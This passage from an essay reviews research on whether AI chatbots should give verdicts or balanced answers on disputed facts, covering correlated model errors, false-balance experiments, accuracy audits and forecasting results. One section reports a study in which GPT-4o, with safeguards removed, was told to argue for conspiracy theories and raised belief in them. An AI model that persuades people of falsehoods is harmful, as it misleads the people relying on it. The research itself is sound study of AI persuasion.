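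Whether errors are concentrated or spread out matters when the harm isn't proportional to the number of people misled. Hospitals could probably treat the victims if a tenth of a city took a dangerous remedy, but not if everyone did. Concentrating the errors can sometimes reduce harm. Measles can spread when much less than 95% of a population is immune, so a town where a tenth of parents always refused the vaccine would always be at risk. If all the parents relied on one source that was wrong a tenth of the time, the town would be safe nine times out of ten, although the tenth time would be far worse.

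Correlated error can also make mistakes harder to correct. When sources err independently, 900,000 people have the right answer and can argue with the rest, but when a shared source is wrong, there may be hardly anyone left to object. This can lengthen *T*, which in the duration example favours neutrality more than the all-or-nothing outcomes do.

Consulting several chatbots protects less against error than it seems to. If 15 independent advisers were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that their majority was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Weaker models may have outvoted the best one on some questions, but the models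 that answered incorrectly also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one tempting wrong option can mislead people who have never met. Whatever the cause, three chatbots that give the same verdict provide much less than three times the evidence that one does.

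A shared source can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one candidate. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by using a common ranking, but together they hire better people if each makes its own less accurate ranking, because the second ranking adds new information. The result doesn't carry over directly to factual questions, because any number of people can believe the same truth, while two firms can't hire the same candidate.

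Neutral answers can also be correlated across AIs. If every major AI declined to say whether vaccines cause autism, everyone who wrongly believed they do would miss the correction at the same time. A neutralist can fairly reply that this is less harmful than a shared wrong verdict, because withholding a conclusion leaves people with the mix of opinions they already had, some of which are right. This reply is weaker when the AIs present both sides as balanced, which could give everyone the same false impression that the evidence is evenly split.

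### Scientists, propagandists and a fair journalist

The duration example assumes how long people stay mistaken. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model in which that time depends on which evidence people see.

A group of scientists compares two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, as everyone knows. Treatment B in fact works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each begins with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those above 50% try B on a number of patients, while the others use A and learn nothing new. They share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, so that 25% confidence means odds of 1 to 3, the rule is

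new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

Someone who is 25% confident that a treatment works becomes about 33% confident if a study of ten patients finds six successes, and about 18% confident if it finds four. Roughly a quarter of studies this small point the wrong way by chance.

The model also includes policy makers, who start out doubting B, run no studies and learn from the scientists they listen to. In one version, a propagandist also sends them every real result that favours A. Nobody invents or hides any data, yet under many settings the policy makers become nearly certain that A is better while the scientists correctly settle on B. The propagandist has less success when studies are large, when B is much better than A, or when policy makers listen to more scientists.

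Another version replaces the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source. The researchers had in mind the Fairness Doctrine, which required US broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way from 1949 to 1987. Each round, the fair journalist shares one result favouring B and one favouring A. If the latest round produced nothing for one side, the journalist repeats that side's result from the previous round. Weatherall and colleagues compared this rule with sharing two results at random and with sharing every result.

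The policy makers still moved towards the truth under fair reporting, but much more slowly. Fair reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than the other methods did, and often left them substantially less accurate when the scientists reached agreement.

Suppose each study has ten patients and every scientist tests B. A study with six successes and a study with four cancel out exactly, so a policy maker who is 25% sure that B is better stays at 25% after seeing both. Over many rounds, confidence in B rises slowly because the studies favouring it tend to be slightly more lopsided. A fair pair, with one study for B and one against, provides on average about a quarter as much net evidence as two results picked at random. The policy maker would need roughly 54 rounds of fair pairs to become 99% sure of the truth, compared with about 14 under random reporting.

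O'Connor and Weatherall made the same point for general readers in their book *The Misinformation Age*. In *Q&A The Misinformation Age*, an interview published by their university, UCI, O'Connor says there is usually more evidence for true things than for false ones, so presenting both evenly means "giving too much misleading evidence".

The model is good evidence that balance can delay the truth even when every reported result is real and every reader reasons well. But three of its features favour the critics of neutrality. First, it measures policy makers' beliefs in runs where the scientists reached the right answer, so it shows the harm balance does when experts are right but not its possible benefits when they are wrong, which is the case neutralists worry about. Second, the policy makers don't realise that the journalist always picks one result from each side. A reader who knew this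 would learn little from the apparent tie and might look elsewhere. Third, no journalist in the model gives verdicts. The best-performing journalist reports all the evidence, which is closer to a weight-of-evidence statement than to a verdict.

### When less communication helps

A different result from the same family of models better supports the neutralists' case. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that groups of scientists sometimes reach the truth more reliably when they hear less from one another.

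In his example, four medical researchers give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. The new treatment is better, but only the last two researchers think so and test it. By chance, both get mildly discouraging results. Once all four have heard both results, their confidence falls to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all then use the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never correct the mistake. If the most confident researcher had known only her own result, she would have stayed above 50% and run another trial.

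Zollman then simulated larger groups. When everyone saw everyone's results, groups learned faster than those arranged in a ring, where each researcher heard only from two neighbours, but they settled on the worse treatment more often. An AI that every researcher consults may resemble the "royal family", a few individuals whose results everybody sees, in an earlier version of the model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In their infinitely large community, adding a royal family made it possible for everyone to end up wrong. But when Zollman compared small networks, the total number of connections mattered, and having a few people at the centre did not.

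*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit mostly disappeared. Zollman had made the treatments almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5% of the time or more. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group got the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring always got the right answer but took 1,977 rounds.

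Limiting communication helps only when the question is hard, meaning that the group is small, the studies are small or the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that even then there are better remedies than keeping people from good data, such as requiring more evidence before anyone settles on an answer or having some researchers keep testing the less promising option. They also doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble the settings where limiting communication helps.

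The benefit also depends on whether people's beliefs determine what they investigate. If an AI persuades every cancer researcher that a line of work is hopeless, the evidence that would have corrected the AI may never appear. But a parent who asks about vaccines isn't going to run a trial, so leaving that parent unsure does nothing for discovery. When the public is in doubt, slow agreement among scientists can even do harm. Weatherall and colleagues found that long scientific debates could help scientists reach the truth while giving a propagandist more time to mislead everyone else.

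Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, found a related effect among people who do generate evidence by their choices, such as diners choosing a restaurant. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. In the long run, sharing a single record is more likely to leave society unable to tell which option is best than keeping several separate ones, because an early run of bad luck can put everyone off the better option. But a little experimenting, or a minority of users who ignore the advice, can prevent this. An AI shared by researchers could therefore give its verdict and also point out neglected alternatives worth testing.

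People can also go wrong together when they share conclusions without the evidence behind them. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes a game in which each player privately draws three marbles from a bag, then announces whether the bag holds mostly red or mostly blue. A player who draws two blue and one red, but has heard earlier players say "red", will sensibly say "red" too. Later players do the same, and the group can end up wrong even though its draws together pointed to the right answer. Groups in laboratory versions of the game also failed to use all their information. If the players announced their draws instead, anyone could add them up. A flat verdict, like the announcement "red", leaves out the evidence behind it. Readers who get the evidence along with the verdict can combine it with what they know themselves.

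## How balanced answers change what people believe

How much harm a balanced answer does depends on whether it leaves readers' beliefs unchanged or pulls them towards an even split. Psychologists have tested this mostly by giving people news stories and then asking what they think. They have since run experiments with chatbots, but usually to measure how well an AI can argue people out of a belief rather than how a balanced answer affects what they believe.

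### Balanced stories about vaccines and autism

The communication researchers Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke ran two of the best-known experiments. For *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), they gave each of 320 undergraduates one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only the claims for it, one only the claims against it, and one had nothing to do with health. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and thought experts were less certain too. They were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

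The other experiment used the same design with 327 people. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, found that readers of balanced articles were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for the lower certainty. This fits Grice's theory if readers first concluded that experts were divided and then adjusted their own view. The statistics alone can't prove that order, since readers might have come to doubt vaccines first and then assumed that some experts shared their doubts.

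The effect was probably modest. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) took 0.34 standard deviations as a typical effect from earlier research on false balance when they planned the experiment in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. With an effect of that size, the average reader of a balanced article would be more doubtful than about 63% of the people who hadn't read it.

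A balanced article also contains arguments for the link that readers of a one-sided article never see, so some of the lost certainty may come from those arguments rather than from the format. To isolate the effect of balance, an experimenter has to tell both groups how the experts divide and show only one group the opposing views.

### When readers can see the count

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, studied this question using film reviews and economics. In the film experiments, he showed people how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. Most critics had liked five of the films, and opinion was divided on the other five. Some people also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative,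 labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score out of 100.

People who read the excerpts separated the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply, by 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two versions of the experiment. The excerpts should have made almost no difference, because everybody had the full count. In a third version, Koehler made people rate each excerpt before scoring the film, and the effect rose to 0.59. He suggests that balance may therefore do more harm outside the laboratory, where people pay more attention to a lively quotation than to a background statistic.

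Participants in the third version also said how much the critics had agreed overall. Those who had read the clashing excerpts reported over a standard deviation less agreement. This is partly to be expected, since they had just read ten pairs of contradictory reviews. Still, the excerpts distorted their overall impression much more than their estimates of the scores.

In the economics experiment, 393 people saw how a panel of leading American economists had voted on one of four statements. Nearly all the economists agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% accepted and 2% rejected the claim that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two, about robots and the minimum wage. Half the participants saw only the percentages, while the others also read a comment from an economist on each side.

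The paired comments lowered perceived agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists accepted, and made little difference on the others. They also made people less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The effects were small. After Koehler set other factors aside, the comments' influence on how well people told consensus from division accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement. When he asked how many of 20 more economists would accept the statement, the comments had no statistically significant effect of this kind. People could apparently still use the percentages, but were less sure that the matter was settled.

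Balanced comments thus distorted people's impressions of expert opinion where it was one-sided, and did so very little where experts were divided. This gives some support for treating vaccines and the origin of COVID-19 differently. But Koehler measured what people thought about experts, not whether the comments changed their own views, and he avoided subjects people were likely to feel strongly about.

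### Do weight-of-evidence statements repair the damage?

Koehler's result seems discouraging for fixing a balanced answer by adding a sentence about the evidence, but experiments on climate change are more encouraging. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a statement of the consensus view accompanied them. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, this happened whatever the source of the contrarian view. But when people then read a statement about the weight of evidence, the drop disappeared, and some of their beliefs became more accurate than before.

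These findings are compatible. Koehler compared people who saw only the count with people who saw the count and two opposing comments. His result means that the comments still do some harm when readers have the count, not that the count is useless. A statement about the evidence may undo most of the harm and still leave readers slightly worse off than if they had never seen the opposing comments.

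The wording and presentation of a statement about expert agreement seem to matter. Koehler describes earlier research in which a vague remark that an expert was one of the few who disagreed only partly offset false balance. In another experiment he cites, a numerical statement about vaccines and autism worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. An AI that gives a figure and says which experts it covers therefore probably helps readers more than one that writes "most experts disagree."

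A statement about expert agreement can also change minds when it appears without opposing views. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) told some of 206 American adults that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe. Belief in a link with autism averaged 2.15 among those who saw a consensus message and 3.07 among those who didn't, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. But the comparison group had only 43 people. The 90% message also claimed agreement on what parents should be required to do, so it mixed a factual finding with a policy. An AI that copied it would give people who oppose compulsory vaccination a good reason to complain.

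Schmid and colleagues tested a more visual way of conveying the weight of evidence. In three experiments, 887 German university students read about an invented disease called dysomeria and a vaccine against it, then watched a mock television debate. In some versions three advocates of science faced three opponents of the vaccine, and in others five advocates faced one opponent. Watching the debate made students less favourable to the vaccine on average, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that outnumbering the opponents helped. Most students had noticed the imbalance. In each of the two larger experiments, about 80% or more could recall exactly how many advocates took part.

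A warning before the debate worked better. It explained false balance without saying whether the debate was an example, and it reduced the damage to students' confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get it. The effects were small, accounting for 1.8% to 3.7% of the relevant variation, and in the last experiment the warning did not significantly protect students' general attitudes. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes a similar approach to a falsely balanced climate article. Before reading it, some people learned how the tobacco industry had used false balance to confuse the public, and the researchers concluded that exposing such techniques makes them less effective.

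An advocate who answered the opponent's claims helped much more than either the extra guests or the warning. In the two larger debate experiments, rebuttals accounted for 6% to 15% of the variation. In six earlier experiments, Schmid and Betsch (2019, *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*) found that leaving a science denier unanswered harmed people's attitudes and intentions.

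An AI that reports how experts are divided should therefore help its readers more if it also explains why most of them reject the minority view. The five-to-one panel's failure is weaker evidence against reporting the division itself, because the panel's makeup reflects whom the producers invited, whereas "97% of climate scientists" describes a whole field.

### Disputes that nobody resolves

Raymond Pingree's research gives some reason to doubt that leaving a dispute unresolved encourages people to investigate for themselves, as defenders of neutrality might hope. Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports* (2011) describes how he gave 538 students a story about a fictional health care bill, with disputes over its cost and over whether it duplicated an existing programme. Two versions of the story only reported the competing claims, while two gave facts showing which side was right. Among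 students interested in health care, those who read an unresolved version felt less able to find the truth in politics generally, which Pingree measured partly by asking whether they could figure out the facts behind most political disputes if they wanted to.

In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs*, Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014) gave 436 undergraduates a story about a protest over labour and environmental issues. Half of them read a version with three extra paragraphs that assessed the competing claims. These readers ended up with more accurate beliefs, whatever their politics. But the extra paragraphs made students who weren't interested in the issues less confident that they could find the truth in politics.

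Someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute usually has some interest in it, so the result for interested readers probably applies better to chatbot users. But Pingree measured how confident people felt about finding the truth, not whether they looked for it. A person who feels sure they can find the facts may also feel no need to check them.

### What happens when an AI argues back

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. The AI responded to each person's specific reasons for believing, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% of them true. Psychologists had often assumed that conspiracy believers were almost immune to evidence, so the size and persistence of the effect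 surprised many of them.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two newer experiments, with 2,193 American adults, on why it works. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who gave a rating of 50 or above, who averaged about 81. They then changed one feature of the conversation at a time and asked for a new rating immediately afterwards.

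| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| People told they would debate the AI | 11.9 |
| People told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
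| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the person | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. An AI that tried only to inform people did about as well as one that tried to persuade them. A developer worried about manipulating its users can therefore tell its AI to stop trying to persuade them without giving up much of the correction.

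Of these conversations, the version without evidence came closest to a flat verdict. The AI still said the theory was false, but it had to rely on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and it reduced belief only about a third as much as the standard conversation did. This supports giving reasons with a verdict, as a revisable verdict does. The test is imperfect because a real flat verdict would be a single sentence without the stories.

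Even the best conversations had a limited effect. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, less than a fifth of the way towards rejecting the theory, and only 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. A calculation that assumes readers adopt an AI's verdict, or even move halfway towards it, greatly overstates how much one conversation changes a firm belief.

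*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people believe misinformation less but gave them no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones. That is a shortcoming for anyone who wants AI to protect independent inquiry, though a balanced answer wouldn't necessarily teach the skill either.

### Hedged and confident answers

The wording of an AI's answer changes how people respond even when its content stays the same. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans judge factual claims, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, before and after reading an AI's answer. Some answers gave a single fact and source, and others gave several facts, sources and statistics. The AI hedged ("I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro"), answered plainly, or used phrases such as "undoubtedly".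 Its answers were always correct, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

Detailed answers in a plain tone changed beliefs most. Emphatic wording also moved people towards the AI's position, but made fewer of them switch sides. When the AI hedged, people were more likely to move away from its position, partly because some misread which side it was on.

Hedging therefore has a drawback when the AI is right. But these hedges were poorly calibrated, because the AI wrote "might" even though it was right every time. A calibrated AI would hedge only on claims that sometimes turn out false, where caution should help. Wu and colleagues cite research by Kim and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on an AI's wrong answers. They also cite a study by Xu and others in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty raised both trust and performance. None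 of the answers in Wu's experiment gave a percentage, so the results don't show how readers would respond to "about 65% confident".

The experiment also gives little support to the claim that people accept whatever a chatbot tells them. Participants judged 63.3% of the factual claims correctly before they saw the AI's answer and 80.0% afterwards. If they had accepted every answer, they would have judged all the claims correctly. A fifth of their final judgments were still wrong, even though they had a small bonus for accuracy and 94% of them reported at least moderate trust in AI. Misreading explains some of these errors.

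### AI can argue for falsehoods too

Participants in Wu's experiment also judged matters of opinion, where the AI was equally likely to support or oppose their initial view. Agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, almost as large a gain as on the factual claims. An AI can evidently move people towards whichever side it takes. Wu and colleagues also cite Danry and others, who found that misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

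*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports the most direct test. About 2,700 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

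This is good evidence for part of the case for neutrality, because an AI can persuade people whether or not it is right. The AI that had to stick to accurate information did worse, which shows that truth has some advantage, but only if the AI has its facts right. In March 2020 an AI could have sincerely explained, with sources, why COVID-19 was not airborne, and it would probably have convinced its readers. The features that make a verdict good at correcting mistakes also make it more dangerous when it is wrong.

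### Do verdicts provoke distrust?

The backfire effect, in which correcting a mistaken belief strengthens it, seems to be uncommon, though some people fear it. Scientific American reports that newer research has found it only in particular circumstances, such as when information challenges someone's basic beliefs about society. Pingree and colleagues found no sign of it, and their readers rated a story that assessed the claims as slightly more credible and less biased than one that didn't (5.64 against 5.23 on a scale from 0 to 10). But the American Press Institute, which published those ratings, notes that the assessment partly favoured each side. Readers might have rated the story lower if it had found entirely against their side.

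Corrections from an AI work somewhat better on people who trust AI more. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the AI reduced belief by about 2 points more for each step up a seven-point scale of trust. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than people who had talked to the AI about something else. The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

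These results weaken the claim that people who distrust an AI will ignore its verdicts. They provide less evidence about whether verdicts reduce trust over time. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a user who dislikes an answer can switch to another chatbot, so a developer whose AI gives unwelcome verdicts may lose some users while correcting others. In Costello's second experiment, about 5% of those assigned to the full conversation dropped out after starting, compared with under 1% of those who read a single message, although the conversation also took longer. In the experiment with both kinds of AI, people rated the one that promoted conspiracies more favourably than the one that argued against them.

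### From newspapers to chatbots

None of these experiments directly tested false balance in AI answers, and no well-known study appears to have done so. A direct test would give some people a balanced AI answer to a question like the one about vaccines, give others a verdict, and compare what the two groups then believed. Wu and colleagues came closest, but even their hedged answers pointed to the right option. Stray and colleagues showed people balanced AI answers in 2026, but on questions of value, and they measured approval rather than belief.

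The findings about newspapers probably apply in part to AI answers. A single tailored message from an AI had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so much of what changes people's minds is the text itself, which a newspaper can also provide. There is no obvious reason why readers who infer from a balanced article that experts are divided would not infer the same from a balanced chatbot answer. They might do so more readily if they expect an AI to know the state of the evidence and mention it.

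Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Journalists quote named people with vivid stories, while chatbots usually summarise both sides in the same even tone, and Koehler found that balance did more harm when people paid close attention to the opposing voices. It is also unclear how often chatbots produce false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that three open models did not shift towards false balance when users expressed doubts about climate change, vaccines or evolution.

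Unlike newspaper readers, chatbot users can also ask which side has the better evidence. An AI that gave a balanced answer at first but replied honestly to that question could undo much of the damage, at least for users who thought to ask. An AI that followed a strict rule of neutrality would again have to decline to take a side.

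## How accurate and correctable AI verdicts are

An AI that tells people which side has the better evidence helps them only if it is usually right. On the third view, it must also state its confidence honestly and change its answer when better evidence arrives. Companies and university teams have tested how accurate the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 are, mostly on news. Fewer have tested whether the chatbots are right more often when they express more confidence. Outsiders can see little of how developers correct mistakes.

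### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots did so in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. On their face, these results support the case for neutral AI.

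According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten provably false claims that are spreading online for each audit and put each claim to every chatbot in three ways. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, another assumes that it is true, and the last imitates someone trying to produce misinformation. The analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim with only a word of caution counts as misinformation.

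False answers and refusals together fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025). All other responses were debunks, so debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Per 100 prompts, the later chatbots gave 17 more false answers and 31 fewer refusals. They therefore did more harm overall only if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a refusal, which many people think it is.

The chatbots stopped declining prompts, but they also changed in other ways. If the end of refusals had been the only change, they would have been right on only 14 of the 31 prompts they had previously declined, and an AI that is wrong more than half the time on some kind of question should not answer it. But Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later, according to The Decoder. It had not been declining any prompts, so an end to refusals can't explain its fall. NewsGuard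 puts much of the blame on web search, which the chatbots adopted that year and which led them to unreliable sites, some set up by propagandists. Claude's rate did not change, Axios reported.

The results also vary widely from month to month. Each audit uses only ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot gets wrong can add ten percentage points to the result. The table adds figures from NewsGuard's June 2025 report and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which both covered 11 chatbots.

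| Month | False | Declined | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

In July 2025 the chatbots rarely declined to answer and repeated false claims only slightly more often than in 2024. NewsGuard's anniversary comparison would have looked like good news if it had been published a month earlier. By January 2026 the chatbots were repeating false claims just over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

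Every claim in these audits is false, so a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score. Some of the non-responses may also have been refusals to help write propaganda, which don't keep an answer from anyone asking in good faith. The trend therefore gives developers a reason to withhold a verdict when a search finds only dubious sources, as often happens with breaking news, but little reason to do so on vaccines and autism, which researchers have studied for decades. NewsGuard also supplies data that developers use to prevent such errors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need that data.

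### Tests of newer chatbots

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an account of a test it ran with NewsGuard. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. A response passed only if it began with an accurate answer, analysed the claim or its source correctly, and reached the right conclusion.

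About three-quarters of the responses passed. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, every chatbot pointed out that Russia had shelled it. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did, which is where many people would look if a chatbot gave no verdict. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

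A caveat isn't enough if it comes too late. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it. The answer included no caveat until its sixth paragraph. A calibrated answer should mention uncertainty, as this one did, but many readers will have stopped before they reach that point.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on more ordinary news than propaganda. For two weeks in February 2026, they turned each day's BBC reports, in six languages, into multiple-choice questions with five options. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions, and a program marked the answers. The average score was 88.1%, with Gemini 3 Flash highest at 95.6% and GPT-5 at 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller model, scored 69.0%.

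Suzgun and colleagues gave chatbots five options to choose from, which people don't do in ordinary use. When they removed the options from a single day's questions, average accuracy fell from about 87% to about 71%. They also altered some questions to include a subtle mistake, such as crediting a statistic to the wrong think tank. The four chatbots they tested this way had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions, but scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

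This result is troubling for anyone who hopes AI will correct entrenched errors, because people who hold a mistaken belief often build it into their questions. Someone who believes vaccines cause autism may ask which ingredient is responsible. That mistake should be much easier for a chatbot to spot than a wrong think tank, since many pages discuss it, but the test shows that a high score on well-formed questions doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will catch it.

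The startup Forum AI got much worse results in May 2026. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, it gave four chatbots 3,136 prompts on politics, health, the economy and other news. Forum AI adjusted AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, then had them mark the answers for accuracy, neutrality and source quality. About 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error. The figure for elections was nearly 36%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

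Forum AI's headline figure, that 90% of election answers were flawed, counts political bias and poor sources as well as errors, so an answer with every fact right could still fail. Even the 36% figure is weak evidence about verdicts, because a long answer may contain many factual statements. If an answer has 20, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, about a third of such answers will contain a mistake. Many of the errors Forum AI describes are mistakes in single details, such as a share price that is off by a few dollars. The judges' disagreement with the experts is also large compared with the 9% error rate the judges found for ChatGPT. Forum AI also gains if developers and the public decide that chatbots need outside testing.

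The chatbots ranked differently in different tests. Grok came second of six in Suzgun's test but last of four in Forum AI's. ChatGPT lagged behind its main rivals in Suzgun's test but was the most accurate in Forum AI's. The tests used different chatbot versions and questions, so none of these percentages should be treated as the accuracy of AI in general.

Suzgun and colleagues found that over 70% of the chatbot's mistakes occurred because it found no relevant source, or found one on the same topic that gave different details. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar result with political claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best setup scored 0.90 when researchers supplied summaries of professional fact-checks, compared with 0.27 without them. The summaries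 often contained the answer, so the task was close to looking it up. Still, both results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on whether good evidence is easy to find.

That should make verdicts safest on questions that researchers have studied thoroughly. A February 2025 audit of five chatbots partly fits this expectation. HealthDay (2026) reports that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked the chatbots about health topics that attract misinformation, and two experts rated about half the answers as problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Those chatbots are now old, and HealthDay's summary includes no separate error rate for vaccines.

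A flat verdict needs 75% accuracy to beat an even split. The better chatbots probably exceed that on well-studied questions with no false premise, but not on every kind of question people ask.

### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting tournaments can test calibration because the outcomes become known. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has run a series of tournaments in which AI bots and paid human forecasters assign probabilities to the same events. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The bots can't see the humans' forecasts.

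In the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by between 9 and 20 points per question. These Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions a 20-point gap means the bots gave the eventual outcome roughly four-fifths of the probability the professionals did. Metaculus found that the gap shrank to 1.25 points on 99 shared questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance.

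In July 2026, Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly concluded that several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. But the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the researchers had to extrapolate.

These scores reward both discrimination and calibration, so good discrimination can make up for slight overconfidence. But a badly calibrated team would struggle to match professionals under a logarithmic score. AI systems can evidently produce useful probabilities.

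A person who asks an ordinary chatbot how likely something is will probably get a worse forecast than the best forecasting bots would give. The bot that won in spring 2026 ran several searches in parallel, consulted more than one model and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own that gave different models the same fairly simple prompt, and only one finished in the top 20. When Wilson combined all 274 of the summer's bots, the team trailed the professionals by 12 points.

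### Whether "probably" means anything

Most chatbot answers contain words such as "likely" or "perhaps" rather than percentages. A developer could give those words fixed meanings, but current models don't use them consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026) gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by having it answer the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the other answers were consistent with the statement. They then averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase. A model could use "perhaps" in an odd way and still pass this test, as long as it did so consistently.

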